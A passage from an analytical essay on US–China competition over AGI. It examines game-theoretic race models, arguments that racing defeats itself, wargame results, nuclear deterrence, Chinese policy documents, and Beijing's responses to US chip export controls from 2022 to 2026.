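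A country that expects to do well as a follower has the opposite incentive. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits a possible second-mover advantage, and they note evidence that China cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If Beijing thinks that B is about as large as A, it has little to gain by accelerating, and even a small shared risk would be reason enough not to. The two countries would then be playing different games, although the model gives them identical payoffs and beliefs.

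They also study a race that lasts many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect interim returns from the AI they have. Let C be the return to a country when both keep to the baseline and F the return to one that accelerates alone. If each country has to choose one pace and keep to it, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p) ÷ p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

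When AGI looks distant, p is close to 1 and the prize has little effect on the choice. In the example, accelerating alone is worth 16 and the shared cost is 10. If the chance of AGI in any round is one in ten, restraint holds as long as its payoff per round is about 0.7 higher than that of accelerating alone. If the chance is one in two, the difference has to be 6. An agreement that both governments find easy to keep today could therefore fail as AGI approaches, even if both were sincere.

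Countries can do better if they punish each other for accelerating. In a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger, both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If AGI is far enough away, this sustains restraint whenever mutual restraint is better for both countries in each round than mutual acceleration. But a government can punish only what it can detect, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize ways to verify what a rival is doing.

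Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, but lets each side sabotage the other. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, yet sabotage is each side's best choice whatever its rival does. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of striking first, each of which makes the competition worse. Only the cumulative risk of misuse, misaligned AI or proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

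The two RAND papers disagree about the effect of repeated play, which Abraham and colleagues find can support restraint while AGI is far off. They agree that a larger prize pushes states towards racing and that a shared danger pulls them back, a result that follows from almost any sensible choice of payoffs. Which equilibrium applies depends on how large the prize and the danger look to the leaders of the United States and China, and neither paper provides evidence about that.

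### The argument that the race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against racing from the racers' own premises. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. They derive three dangers from these premises.

The first is war. If an American project threatened to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have reason to attack its data centres and chip factories before it was complete, betting that a limited strike would not bring a full nuclear reply. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. China might not have recognised what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its project, but data centres of that size are hard to conceal.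 Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety work. Good security against spies does not help either, because a rival that cannot keep up by stealing the technology has more reason to attack.

The other two risks are loss of control and the concentration of power at home. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic. For its advantage to be decisive, its abilities would also have to improve too fast for rivals to keep up, which leaves little time to check whether the methods of control still work. If the system did obey its makers, the few people who commanded it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states, which might end American democracy even if the United States had raced to protect it.

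If they are right, racing alone is much worse than mutual restraint, and the game is a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to restrain itself if the other will. Their example sets R at 10, T at 2, P at 1 and S at 0. (Their table shows these values only if one reads the column player's payoff first.) These numbers give a trust threshold of 0.11, so verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect.

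The low threshold depends heavily on S, the payoff for holding back alone. In the example, S is only slightly worse than P, the payoff for a race, although Katzke and Futerman say that a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If S is −40 and the other payoffs are unchanged, the threshold rises to 0.84. They could reply that a race is nearly as bad as defeat, because it may also end in war or loss of control, so P should be lowered too. The disagreement is then about whether losing a race is much worse than taking part in one. People who want to race think it is, and the premise of a decisive advantage doesn't settle whether they are right.

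Another of their examples shows the same difficulty more clearly. The United States is on the verge of superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build the system instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about survival will go ahead. To stop, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger of war and the threat to democracy must be added to the 10 per cent. If they brought the total to 30 per cent, the state would stop once it was more than 70 per cent sure that China would not build it. That threshold is easier to meet, but it still requires a lot of trust between Washington and Beijing.

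Researchers also disagree about whether inspectors could provide that much confidence. Katzke and Futerman rely on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses of a technology and when the technology is not deeply integrated into civilian life. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a project to build superintelligence would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. Vaynman and Volpe are less hopeful in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, where they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control and propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their case would weaken if developers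 learned to spread training over many sites or use fewer chips.

Even if every step is correct, the argument shows only that mutual restraint is better than a race. It does not show that a state should hold back when it expects its rival to race, because in a trust dilemma the best reply to racing is to race. Defenders of the deterrence model usually expect China to race.

### What players did in simulated races

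A simulation at least puts people in the position that the models describe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Participants play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. They compete over researchers, chips and data until someone reaches "radically transformative AI", the game's term for AI that could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

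Companies usually raced and told governments that they cared about safety, but often neglected it internally. The players tended to divide into an American and a Chinese bloc. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used force to stop it from deploying its AI. Sometimes the governments negotiated at the last moment, but they rarely found terms that satisfied both. Players who did sign an agreement often broke it, so some games ended in cyberattacks or fighting. The best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years and agreed on strict verification.

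The game often had more than one winner, but players acted as though the winner would take everything. Several teams frequently reached transformative AI at the same time, and theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events.

The three facilitators came away more worried about a race, and more willing to accept that China might win one, provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They came to see such guarantees, for democratic and non-democratic governments alike, as critical. In the payoff game, a guarantee raises S by making it less bad to come second, so a state has less reason to race or attack.

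These games are weak evidence about governments. The facilitators drew the lessons from memory, with written records of only 17 of the 43 games, and they had helped shape the game they were judging. Some of the results also follow from the rules, since the designers set up the game so that companies run ahead of governments that fail to act. Players don't face the real consequences of their decisions, such as ordering a strike on Taiwan. Katzke and Futerman cite these games to support their claim that a race could lead to war, so the two works are not independent evidence for it.

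### Why the state falling behind might attack

Players who used force at the end behaved as theories of preventive war would predict. The political scientist Robert Powell explained the logic in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). War is costly, so two states should normally prefer a bargain that reflects what each could expect from fighting. The bargain fails if the balance of power is about to shift sharply, because the rising state cannot bind itself to honour today's terms once it is stronger.

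Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. If the declining state fights today, it can expect to end up with 40 after subtracting its losses from the war. If it waits until its rival has superintelligence, it can expect 5. It will accept any settlement that really leaves it with 40. The rival may sincerely offer one, but once it has superintelligence it will have no reason to leave the other side more than 5. To prevent war, the rival must hand over 35 now in a form it cannot take back. If it has nothing like that to give, the declining state does better to fight.

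The bargain in this example breaks down because the shift is so large, even though neither state is greedy or mistaken. A decisive prize is the largest shift imaginable. The guarantees of autonomy that the facilitators favoured face the same problem, which Delaney also saw in promises of restraint.

Karl Mueller writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that such a war starts only if leaders see a motive for attack and decide, after considering the risks, that attacking is a good idea. Beijing might not see even a motive. If it is deliberately following the Americans, destroying their laboratories would only deprive it of something to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company.

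Mueller stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are right. A state could attack because it expected a rival's AGI to make nuclear weapons useless, even if no AI could ever do that. He adds that the first state to reach AGI might also strike, to keep its monopoly.

### Nuclear weapons and the size of the prize

The high trust threshold, the failed bargain and the motive for preventive attack all depend on the premise that the winner could overpower a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon rejects this premise in a chapter of the same collection, where he holds that AGI could not give its owner a reliable way to destroy another major power's nuclear forces or block its retaliation.

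A disarming strike has to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden warhead at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps must go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. Fearon argues that a smarter attacker would still face these obstacles, because some of them come from a lack of information. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in a closed room, no computer outside the room can know the result. A defender can also add decoys, move its launchers at random, and keep its command systems off networks that an AI might penetrate.

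Fearon is just as doubtful about a perfect defence. Missiles that change course unpredictably are hard to intercept, and a state that no longer trusted its missiles could deliver its weapons in other ways. Russia, worried about American missile defences, has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo. A state could also smuggle small warheads into its rival's territory in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs. An AGI that could foil every countermeasure would be a god, and Fearon thinks the only policy that could follow from assuming this is to destroy all work on AI everywhere.

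Short of that, Fearon expects nuclear weapons to deter as they do now. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the American population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it very hard to invade. So even if AGI gave the United States an immensely larger economy and better conventional forces, it could not conquer China, or coerce it over anything that China cared about enough to risk nuclear war. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk wins. Unlike in a wrestling match, strength alone does not decide the outcome.

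If Fearon is right, coming second is bad but not ruinous. A country could still suffer from cyberattacks, or lose ground in a conventional conflict over territory that matters less to one side than to the other. If S is set at −5 to reflect this, and R, T and P stay as they were for the decisive prize, the trust threshold falls from 0.93 to 0.70. The case for preventive attack also weakens, because the declining state no longer expects to be left with almost nothing, and attacking a nuclear power was always a dangerous way to avoid that. Katzke and Futerman would have to accept this, because they say superintelligence would have to undermine nuclear deterrence to be decisive. A reader who believes Fearon can therefore reject both the racers' premise and much of Katzke and Futerman's warning about war.

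Fearon's argument is strongest against a sudden, total victory and less reassuring about the years in which states would adjust. He grants that AGI could make a first strike against existing nuclear forces more likely to succeed, and that the countermeasures could be dangerous. A government might launch missiles it could no longer contact, or hide warheads close to foreign cities. He thinks leaders would rarely attempt a premeditated strike, but that in a severe crisis each side's fear of the other's first strike could become dangerous. He also makes an exception for highly effective mind control, which he considers fanciful.

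The collection's editors add that a belief in new capabilities can be as destabilising as the capabilities themselves. Fearon's reasoning lowers the trust threshold only for a government that accepts it. Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists value mutual vulnerability. An American who announces that superintelligence will end it is telling them that S is −40. They would have to decide whether to believe him or Fearon, and wrongly believing Fearon would be far worse for them than wrongly believing the American.

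## What Beijing believes about AGI and what it wants

Chinese leaders have said little in public about whether AGI would be decisive, so outsiders have to infer their view from plans, budgets and conduct. The predictions of both models depend on that view. If Beijing believes AGI would be decisive, American talk of building it first should frighten it, and an American pause should look like an opportunity. If it doubts the claim, neither reaction is likely to be strong. What Beijing would do with an advantage is a separate question, because a government could think AGI decisive and want it only for protection, or think it a fantasy and still hope to dominate Asia.

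### AGI in China's official plans

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2025), its guidelines for AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the economy and public services. Their stated purpose is to integrate AI with every industry and field of society and so bring about a "revolutionary leap in productive forces". According to SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, the government wants adoption of AI agents, intelligent devices and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Such targets suit a technology whose value depends on how widely people use it, and have little to do with building anything first. Transformer points out that the guidelines never mention AGI or superintelligence, and that their most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with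 demographic problems.

China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. The plan mentions AGI in one clause, after encouraging work on AI agents, robots and swarms: "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", as translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*. Trivium China, a consultancy, considers this the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI (*15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda*, 2026).

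Even that one mention may mean less than it seems to in English. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that matches human minds. Johanna Costigan, writing for DigiChina, notes that the government left AGI out of its annual work report for 2026. She attributes this to officials seeing AGI as worth including in a five-year plan but not urgent enough for a one-year plan. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* instead concludes that the planners probably don't understand what AGI would mean, since they gave it less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

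If Costigan is right, Chinese officials have considered AGI and made it a modest priority, so more American speeches about it should not change their views much. But they could change their minds quickly, as Aschenbrenner predicted they would, if the forum post is right that they have not yet considered AGI properly.

The planners' comparisons point towards Costigan's view. Transformer quotes an article in the state newspaper *People's Daily* in which the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top economic planning body, likened AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Electricity made countries richer and stronger over decades, but nobody gained lasting dominance by generating it first. The steam engine is a less comforting comparison, because Britain's early lead in steam helped it build the empire that began China's century of humiliation. An official who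 takes that analogy seriously could conclude that falling behind in a general-purpose technology is extremely dangerous, even if no single invention is decisive. Arcesati adds in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

### Computing power and money

Trying to reach AGI by training ever larger models would require an enormous amount of computing power in a few places. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. But the Five-Year Plan contains two possible first steps: feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters", and a national system to monitor computing power and schedule its use.

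Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, another DigiChina contributor, thinks the scheduling system has a more modest purpose, which is to use idle capacity. Local governments had rushed to build data centres without checking whether anyone needed them. A state-backed think tank puts China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28 per cent, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States, so sending work to idle machines is an inexpensive way to get more from scarce chips. The planners also want to lower computing costs for small and medium-sized firms, which is hard to combine with reserving the best chips for one giant project. Still, a government that can locate and direct its computing power could pool it more easily later.

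The gap in spending is also large. Transformer compares Zhipu AI, which raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, with OpenAI, which received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. The comparison is rough because it leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which can pay for AI from their other businesses, and Chinese banks, whose loans to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. But only part of that lending goes to AI, and hardly any can be for building AGI.

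Low spending doesn't prove low interest either, because American controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Beijing's response when chips are available is better evidence. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin reports that after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, the Chinese government made its companies seek approval before buying them. He also cites remarks by the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which suggest that none had yet been sold. Beijing would want every chip it could get if it thought AGI was both decisive and near, but it might turn foreign chips away to give its own chipmakers customers if it expected a contest lasting decades.

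Beijing has also warned officials against spending too much. According to Reuters' *China vows to curb tech investment bubbles, keep AI risks under check* (2026), the Communist Party and the cabinet issued guidelines in October 2026 that told officials to avoid "blind investment" and "swarm-like" rushes into high technology, and said that those responsible for major losses would be held accountable. Few governments would issue such a warning in the middle of a race for survival. But in the same guidelines, Beijing promises breakthroughs in AI theory and core technologies and invokes the "new nationwide system", a state-led method of developing important products faster. Beijing could apply that method to AGI if it changed its mind.

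### Laboratories, soldiers and talk of superintelligence

The heads of several Chinese AI companies do want to build AGI, including the chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, according to Transformer. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign of a Chinese race to superintelligence, but they cite a contrary NBC News report from October 2025, which found that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed.

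Chinese researchers disagree about what AGI is. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that anyone will reach it just by enlarging language models. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, think true AGI must have a body and deal with the physical world. If they are right, a country that fills its factories with robots is also working towards AGI, which weakens the usual contrast between an America that pursues AGI and a China that puts AI into factories. China's planners rank "embodied intelligence", AI that acts through robots or other machines, alongside nuclear fusion and quantum technology.

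These companies' ambitions may not reflect what the government thinks. Charles Sun, writing for DigiChina, argues that the state makes its preferred choices cheaper rather than ordering firms to build particular models. For example, it has proposed that Chinese products receive a 20 per cent discount when government buyers compare bids. Graylin describes laboratories competing for customers. MiniMax earns about 70 per cent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, and Graylin says that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing until it became famous in January 2025. But he adds that the state can direct companies when it believes critical interests are at stake, and that it recently pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

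The laboratories' goals are poor evidence of Beijing's beliefs, but they affect how fast Beijing could act if its beliefs changed. Graylin puts Chinese models two to three months behind American ones, while ChinaTalk estimates six to seven months. By either estimate, China would start close behind the United States if Beijing decided to race.

China's armed forces are already committed to AI. The government promises in its Five-Year Plan to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and to build an "intelligent military system". Janes, the defence publisher, finds that the plan prioritises the shift to "intelligentised" warfare, the official Chinese term for warfare that uses AI throughout the force. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the People's Liberation Army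 wants to use AI to make decisions faster so that it can act before its adversaries.

This is a belief that AI will matter greatly in war by improving many weapons and headquarters at once, which does not require a single breakthrough that ends the contest. The same chapter of the plan commits China to strengthening its "strategic deterrence forces", which include its nuclear missiles, to keep a global strategic balance. A planner who was sure that superintelligence would soon make missiles useless would have little reason to spend more on them, though one who only feared this might build extra missiles to be safe. The commitment therefore fits Fearon's view of AGI somewhat better than Aschenbrenner's but rules out neither.

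In the autumn of 2026, Chinese officials had to respond to President Trump's new use of "superintelligence" as his name for AI. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to his choice of term. Because Trump uses the word for AI in general, this reply is not evidence of whether Beijing expects machines far more capable than people. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from their talks recorded the agreement.

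Xi gave his most detailed recent remarks on AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) lists his themes as open cooperation, security, cultural diversity and a larger role for the United Nations. He insisted that AI must always remain under human control, which is sensible whether or not one expects AI to decide the balance of power.

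### From public documents to private belief

Silence about AGI in Beijing's public plans is only weak evidence of doubt, because a secret programme would not appear in them. The Manhattan Project did not appear in published American budgets, and a government that wanted to overtake its rival would gain by sounding uninterested.

A rough calculation shows how weak. Suppose that Beijing would leave AGI almost entirely out of its public plans with probability 0.9 if it doubted the decisive-advantage claim, and with probability 0.6 if it secretly believed it. Someone who began at even odds would then put the chance that Beijing doubts the claim at

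0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

which is hardly an improvement on not knowing. Costly conduct should count for more. If a doubting government would leave its computing power scattered and limit its purchases of foreign chips with probability 0.9, and a believing one with probability only 0.2, the same person would reach 82 per cent.

The figure of 0.2 may be too low, however. The United States has not gathered its computing power into one state project either, though some of its officials have talked about AI as a race for dominance. A Chinese leader might likewise believe that AGI would be decisive and think that competing companies would reach it sooner than a ministry. A leader who expected decisive AGI in fifteen years could also reject foreign chips now to have better Chinese ones by then. If the probability is 0.5 rather than 0.2, the answer falls to 64 per cent.

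The plans are better evidence of what the government wants its officials to do than of what its leaders believe. Ministries, provinces and state banks take their instructions from documents like AI Plus, and the leadership cannot easily mobilise them for a goal it keeps from them. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that China has not mobilised its economy for a race to AGI, but much less safe to conclude that nobody near Xi believes in one. Economic planners, generals and diplomats might also disagree about AGI.

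Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, thinks officials in Beijing certainly know of the American claim that AGI would be decisive but have probably not thought through its full implications (*A Costly Illusion of Control*, The Cairo Review, 2025). His guess is plausible, and if he is right, they have not yet formed a belief that a search of their papers could find.

### A security seeker or a greedy state?

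Political scientists were arguing about China's aims long before AGI became a common concern. In the best-known pessimistic forecast, John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago argues that great powers try to dominate their own regions because they can never be sure of their rivals' intentions and dominance is the surest protection. On this view, China will try to push the United States out of Asia, much as the United States once kept European powers out of the Americas.

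In Mearsheimer's account, China seeks security, although its pursuit of dominance makes it sound greedy. Reassurance cannot satisfy it because only dominance would make it feel secure. His argument therefore supports the deterrence model's distrust of concessions without relying on that model's claim that concessions look like weakness.

Alastair Iain Johnston, a China specialist at Harvard, disputes the common assumption that China wants to overturn the existing order. In 2003 he compared China's conduct with international rules and institutions and found it hard to call the country clearly revisionist. In 2019 he argued further that there is no single order for China to accept or reject. For instance, China strongly supports the rules that protect state sovereignty but supports those on political rights much less.

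Glaser has applied his own scheme to China, and he is more hopeful than Mearsheimer because the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons allow the United States and China to be secure at the same time. A decisive AGI would remove the conditions his hope depends on. Someone could share Glaser's view of China today and still fear what either country would do once its nuclear weapons no longer protected it.

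Taiwan is a hard case for all three accounts. Beijing regards the island as Chinese territory, so it can describe unification as recovery, while people in Taiwan and Washington would see a forced unification as conquest. Mearsheimer thinks China wants Taiwan both out of national feeling and for its military position. Someone who shares Johnston's view of Chinese aims can treat the claim to Taiwan as a matter of sovereignty that need not lead to other claims. In 2015 Glaser proposed a bargain in which the United States would end its commitment to defend Taiwan, and China would settle its maritime disputes peacefully and accept the American military presence in East Asia. The bargain makes sense only if China's aims are limited. Under the deterrence model, Beijing would take the island and ask for more, and control of Taiwan's chip factories might also strengthen China in AI.

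The Five-Year Plan contains evidence for both sides. It warns that "hegemony and power politics pose greater threats" and tells officials to prepare for worst-case scenarios, as an insecure government would. The same passage welcomes a "profound shift" in the international balance of power, which it says allows China to "make proactive moves" and shape its surroundings. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed this confidence. One of them, Meicen Sun, recalls that five years earlier Chinese science officials mostly worried about falling too far behind the United States. A state that feels both threatened and increasingly powerful could be a security seeker, or it could be the greedy and insecure kind that Glaser thought Jervis had overlooked.

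Chinese technology policy is just as ambiguous. Triolo points out that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces. Chinese planners want to make it easier for the military to adopt advanced civilian technology, and want all major infrastructure to meet the needs of national defence. The two are compatible because an army can use technology from civilian companies. American planners want much the same from American companies, so the policy is not enough to tell whether China is a greedy state or a frightened one.

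Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, makes a stronger case that Beijing's aims reach beyond its borders. Chinese regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", and Drexel argues that China is exporting those values along with cheap models and "smart city" systems built for surveillance. He calls China an "aggressive fast follower" whose ambitions do not depend on AGI, and he doubts that either country will gain a lead large enough to dominate. A sceptic could answer that the regulations mainly protect the Communist Party from its own citizens, and that Chinese companies sell surveillance systems because customers want them. Drexel's evidence that Beijing seeks influence is stronger than his evidence that it would seek dominance if it could.

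Xi, by contrast, used a speech in Shanghai to urge countries to oppose placing one country's security over that of others. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes his remark that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". A security seeker would say this, but so would a greedy state in second place, because sharing and open models help whoever is behind. His words would be better evidence of China's motives if he kept to them after China had taken the lead.

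### Growth at home as the main motive

Some specialists think both models misdescribe Beijing because its AI policy mostly serves domestic goals. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. He thinks AI Plus continues the way Chinese leaders thought about AI six years earlier, before ChatGPT and the American talk of imminent AGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress: efficiency, adoption, and physical integration".

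Graylin compares this to the stag hunt from game theory, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch hares alone. In his version, the United States is hunting the stag, superintelligence, by itself, while China collects hares by putting AI to work in factories, hospitals and developing countries. He thinks China has the better strategy. But the comparison assumes that one hunter cannot catch the stag alone, and people who call AGI decisive deny this. If they are right, China will have made a terrible mistake.

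If Sheehan and Chan are right, American pressure and American restraint would both have little effect on Chinese AI policy. The four cases in the MIT handout all assume that each policy makes the rival behave either better or worse. Beijing would fit none of them, because it would build roughly the same data centres and robots whichever policy Washington chose. It would neither race out of fear of an American race nor be tempted to exploit an American slowdown.

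The Five-Year Plan gives some reason to doubt this. Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, calls it sharper and more concerned with security than the previous plan, which officials drafted before the American chip controls. Chorzempa finds that it resembles the Trump administration's AI plan in several ways. The Chinese plan uses military metaphors, repeatedly urges officials to "accelerate", and calls for China to gain the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". Schaefer thinks the chip controls pushed Beijing to care so much about using computing power efficiently. Chan himself names "industry constraints" as one cause of the Chinese approach, and a shortage of advanced chips is one of those constraints. Policy that looks purely domestic may therefore be partly a response to the American chip controls.

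But these signs mostly show Beijing reacting to the loss of chips, which would hurt even a country that wanted AI only for its factories. All of them could appear even if Chinese leaders did not believe that the first state to reach AGI would dominate the rest. Sheehan and Chan's reading is therefore too strong if it means that Beijing ignores the United States. It is more plausible as a claim about AGI in particular, where Chinese policy still consists of a clause in a plan, a few feasibility studies and the ambitions of private companies.

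It also describes the present. Party officials in Sheehan's account judge a technology by what it can do for them within about five years, and AGI could pass that test once AI systems become capable enough.

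## How Beijing has responded to American claims and pressure

Officials in Beijing draft their AI plans over many months and for many purposes, so the plans are weak evidence of how American conduct affects China. China's actions in the days and months after a particular American move are better evidence. The United States has made many such moves since 2022, mostly restrictions on chips but also a few claims about what winning at AI would bring.

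Under the spiral model, each American move should harden Beijing's position. China retaliates, spends more on whatever Washington is withholding, and may come to want AGI where it did not before. Under the deterrence model, American firmness should make Beijing cautious. It may protest, but it limits its retaliation, seeks an agreement or drops the conduct that Washington objects to, and hardens its position only after American concessions. Some specialists think China's AI policy is driven mostly by domestic concerns. If they are right, Beijing should do roughly what it had already planned.

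Beijing's angry statements are consistent with all of these accounts. In a statement carried by China Daily (2024), the Commerce Ministry called the American chip controls of December 2024 "typical economic coercion". Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman used the same words about a different rule two years later. Because officials use the phrase for different restrictions, it can't show how much any one of them alarmed the leadership.

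### Denial and threat

A rival can avoid a threatened punishment by doing what the threatening state wants, but denial comes with no such condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, used both threats and denial on 7 October 2022.

Most of the measures the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced were meant to deny China technology. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) explains that suppliers now needed a licence to sell China advanced computing chips or the equipment to make them. BIS would by default refuse licences to supply any Chinese-owned factory making advanced memory chips or logic chips of the 16-nanometre generation or better. The announcement did not name any step Beijing could take to end the restrictions.

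The same announcement contained a real threat. BIS checks whether foreign buyers use American goods as they promised, and it needs the host government's cooperation. If Beijing held up a check for 60 days, BIS would put the company on a list of unverified buyers. After another 60 days, BIS could add it to the Entity List, whose members face much tighter licensing. Asia News Network's *China strongly rebukes US’ chip export controls* (2022) reports that BIS added 31 Chinese companies to the unverified list and removed nine, which BIS said had met its requirements. The nine must have met them before the new deadlines applied. Their removal is a small sign that Chinese companies will comply with a narrow demand when they know what will satisfy it.

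Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had blurred the distinction three weeks earlier. Sullivan (2022) told a technology conference that sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into its military equipment. He concluded that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" as well as serve a preventive purpose. He was talking about Russia, but a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the United States would use export controls against China in the same way.

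A policy of denying China computing power has to be judged by how much China ends up with. Graylin thinks the controls on chipmaking equipment held back Huawei and SMIC, two leading Chinese chip companies, in the near term but clearly sped up Chinese alternatives, which are still one or two generations behind. He points out that the gap between the best American and Chinese models, once put at 12 to 14 months, narrowed to two or three while the controls tightened. This weakens the case for the controls, although the gap might have closed faster without them.

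A hypothetical example shows why the two sides can agree on these facts and still disagree about the policy. Suppose the controls deprive China of 60 units of computing power a year, but also alarm Beijing into making 5 extra units at home in the first year and doubling that extra output each year after. The extra output exceeds the loss in the fifth year, when it reaches 80 units. If AGI arrives in the third year, the controls have worked as denial, even if they frightened Beijing badly. If it arrives in the tenth, they may have helped China build the industry they were meant to hold back.

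Paul Triolo writes in the Cairo Review that some defenders of the controls now say a clear American advantage could take a decade to appear. He replies that AGI will probably come well before that, and that Chinese chipmakers will have made great progress by the end of the decade. Each side's judgement of the controls therefore depends on forecasts about AGI and China.

### The sequence from 2022 to 2026

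The table lists the main American moves and what China did after each. The last column gives a reason for China's actions other than alarm at the American move.

| Date | American move | Chinese response | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Protests within days, trade complaint in December | Any exporter might contest such rules |
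| 2022–2023 | The same controls, joined by allies | Licences for gallium and germanium exports, July 2023 | Leverage over a supply China dominates |
| 2022–2024 | Further chip controls | Third round of the state chip fund, May 2024 | The first round came long before the controls |
| November 2024 | Commission proposes a Manhattan Project-like program for AGI | No concerted move to pool computing power by spring 2026 | The proposal was only advice |
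| December 2024 | Wider chip controls | Ban on several mineral exports to the United States, one day later | None as convincing |
| April 2025 | Tariffs on most trading partners | Controls on seven rare earths | The tariffs had no direct link to AI |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Global AI Governance Action Plan, days later | An annual conference set the date |
| October 2025 | More Chinese companies on the Entity List | Wider rare-earth controls | Bargaining before a Trump–Xi meeting |
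| October 2026 | Order that civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI | Protest and an appeal to the AI talks | Beijing wanted a calm summit |
| November 2026 | Rule on rented computing power | Threat of countermeasures, then a longer pause in the mineral ban | Beijing wanted to keep the trade truce |

### The chip controls of October 2022

Sullivan's speech came closer to a decisive-advantage claim than anything else that accompanied the first controls. He said that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He did not mention AGI or say that any lead would be decisive.

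In the text of the rule, BIS (2022) cited narrower concerns about China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. Six days after announcing the controls, however, BIS officials told a public briefing that the new approach reflected Sullivan's words about the largest possible lead, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported. Officials in Beijing therefore had two American explanations, and the second was much more alarming.

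In public, Beijing treated the American policy as a bid for dominance. On 8 October Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that the United States wanted to preserve its "technological hegemony", in the translation used by Reuters (2022). Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also quoted her as saying that Washington could not hold back China's development. Her response fits the spiral model, in which a rival mistakes a protective measure for a bid for dominance. But Sullivan had asked for the largest lead possible, so Mao's description was close to his own account of the policy. If this was the start of a spiral, better mutual understanding might not have prevented it.

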